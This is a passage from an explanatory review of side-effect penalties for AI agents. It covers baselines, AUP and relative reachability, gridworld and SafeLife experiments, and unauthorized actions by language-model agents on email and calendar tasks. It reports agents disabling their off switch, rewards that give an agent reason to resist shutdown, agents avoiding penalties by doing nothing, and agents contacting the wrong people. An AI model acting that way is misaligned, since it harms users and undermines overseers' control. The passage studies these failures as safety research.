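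The forecast also has to account for repairs. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose a broken vase carries a penalty of 10 and no other effects count.

| How the agent pays | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
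|---|---|---|
| At the end, compared with never having acted | 10 | 0 |
| At each step, for losses only | 10 | 10 |
| At each step, for gains and losses | 10 | 20 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 10 as soon as it opens the door, because in the simulation it does not close the door afterwards. Closing the door does not cancel that penalty. If the penalty also counts improvements, closing the door adds another 10, since by then doing nothing would leave the vase broken. Scoring the vase separately would not help, because the problem is the comparison with the baseline.

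Krakovna and colleagues therefore return to the baseline in which the agent never acts. They replace the penalty with a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, counting only tasks the agent could also have completed after doing nothing. They prove that in a world without chance, an agent with no other reward can do no better than follow the baseline, so it has no reason to take anyone's sushi.

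This brings back the problem of the rescued vase. Lindner and colleagues distinguish undoing a means, such as the open door, from undoing the result people wanted, such as the intact vase. An agent should do only the first, but none of these baselines separates the two. Designers could keep rewarding the agent as long as the vase stays safe, but the agent would then have a reason to resist shutdown, and the continuing reward might outweigh other harm.

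### Experiments from 2018 to 2020

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in 2018 with simple Q-learning agents. They averaged results over 20 runs and chose the best of eight penalty weights for each combination. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and AUP both made the agent take the sushi. With the baseline of never having acted, most versions made the agent put the vase back on its belt. With the stepwise baseline, both measures avoided these failures. In a third world, where the agent had to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner, both succeeded with every baseline. The simpler measure of getting back to the baseline always failed there because both possible pushes were irreversible.

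Turner and colleagues tested an agent in five small worlds. The agent should not trap a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to somebody. They drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random and changed one design choice at a time.

| Version | Tests passed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| AUP with the stepwise baseline | 5 | None |
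| AUP without simulated futures | 4 | Off switch |
| AUP that counts only losses | 4 | Off switch |
| AUP compared with never having acted | 4 | Vase |
| AUP compared with the starting state | 3 | Off switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability, losses only, compared with never having acted | 3 | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off switch |

All the penalized agents average over many goals, so the averaging can't explain the differences between them. The tests were unlikely to reveal problems with averaging, because each world contained one obvious side effect.

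The penalty could not distinguish reaching the goal from destroying the agent's ability to do anything, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. When the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good weights can be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may go from an idle agent to a harmful one.

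*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provides a harder test. Its levels are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. The agent is rewarded for creating or removing certain cells, while a separate score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that the reward ignores. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with only one auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress the agent's view into a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward.

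They compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. For each task they generated several sets of eight levels and usually trained five agents per set, mostly for five million steps.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
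| Create cells, with others appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every changed cell, prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the tasks where little moved by itself, but the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, it usually earned none.

Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary goal was enough because destroying patterns makes most goals harder. If so, averaging across goals loses little information in these levels. But four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one. They could not explain this, since more goals had reduced side effects in the earlier grid worlds. In further runs on the easiest task, the same settings left just over half the side effects, compared with 28 per cent before, so the result depends considerably on the levels. They tested the agents on the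 levels used in training. When every episode had a new level, side effects tended to increase but stayed below those of the unpenalized agent.

### Language-model agents

Two recent papers change parts of this method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but averages only the losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary Q-values with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts the penalty's weight after each observed harm.

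The size of a change may be the wrong measure for agents that work with people's files and messages. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and counted actions that the user had not authorized, such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. These occurred in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8 per cent in tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4 per cent in the others. An email to the wrong person barely changes what the agent can do later, so AUP would give it a very small penalty.

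Unauthorized actions are also easier to penalize in training, because a program can check for them, but an agent can still avoid penalties by doing nothing. In *RLVP* (2026), language-model agents that received penalties but no reward for completing the task ended with a success rate of zero in every run. The method worked best when training combined the penalty with a reward for the outcome, credit for following the rules, and examples of compliant behaviour.

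### Separate limits

A designer can instead keep a separate number for each effect, as in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and limit each one. In the factory, a rule that no machine may lose more than 2 allows the agent to slow all ten by 1 and forbids it to destroy one. The owner can tighten the limit for a single machine without changing the others. But limits do not fix a bad baseline. If the agent has to stay close to a world in which the vase breaks, a limit gives it the same reason to put the vase back.

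Lindner and colleagues explain that the weight of a penalty can imply a limit on side effects. With the right weight, maximizing reward minus penalty gives the same solution as obeying that limit. The right weight changes with the circumstances, though. If breaking a machine carries a penalty of 3, the agent leaves it alone when breaking it would add 2 to the reward, but breaks it when an urgent order raises that gain to 4. The limit would forbid breaking it in both cases.

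*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) keeps one Q-value for reward and another for norm violations, because if rewards have no upper bound, a large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty. Setting the reward to zero after a violation would not work either, because it would raise a negative reward to zero, and a second violation would add no further penalty.

A bound on the task reward weakens the argument. If the task reward can never exceed 10 and each violation subtracts 11, no violation can raise the total score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses gaps between weights in this way to rank five separate utilities, placing deference to people, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness and a version of AUP ahead of a bounded task reward. But the AUP term is still a single penalty for many effects, so the ranking protects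 against side effects only as far as that penalty measures them.

The usual objection to separate limits is that they can conflict. Suppose a robot must break nothing and leave nobody in danger, but can reach a trapped person only by breaking a glass door. No action meets both limits, so somebody has to decide which matters more. One answer is to rank the objectives in a fixed order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an agent on one objective at a time and holds each earlier objective at the level it has reached. Researchers disagree about which objective should come first. Sandhya Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and reduce side effects only within an allowed loss of task performance, whereas *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* puts acceptable behaviour first and the agent's own objective second.

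Ranking the effects in a strict order gives the wrong answer when they differ greatly in size. If danger to people always came first, the robot would break every door in the building to reduce somebody's risk by one in a billion. Avoiding this requires an exchange rate between doors and risk, which combines the two effects into one number again. If the effects are recorded separately, the robot needs that rate only when it can't meet both limits, and its owner can set the rate after seeing how many doors each plan would break and how much risk it would remove.
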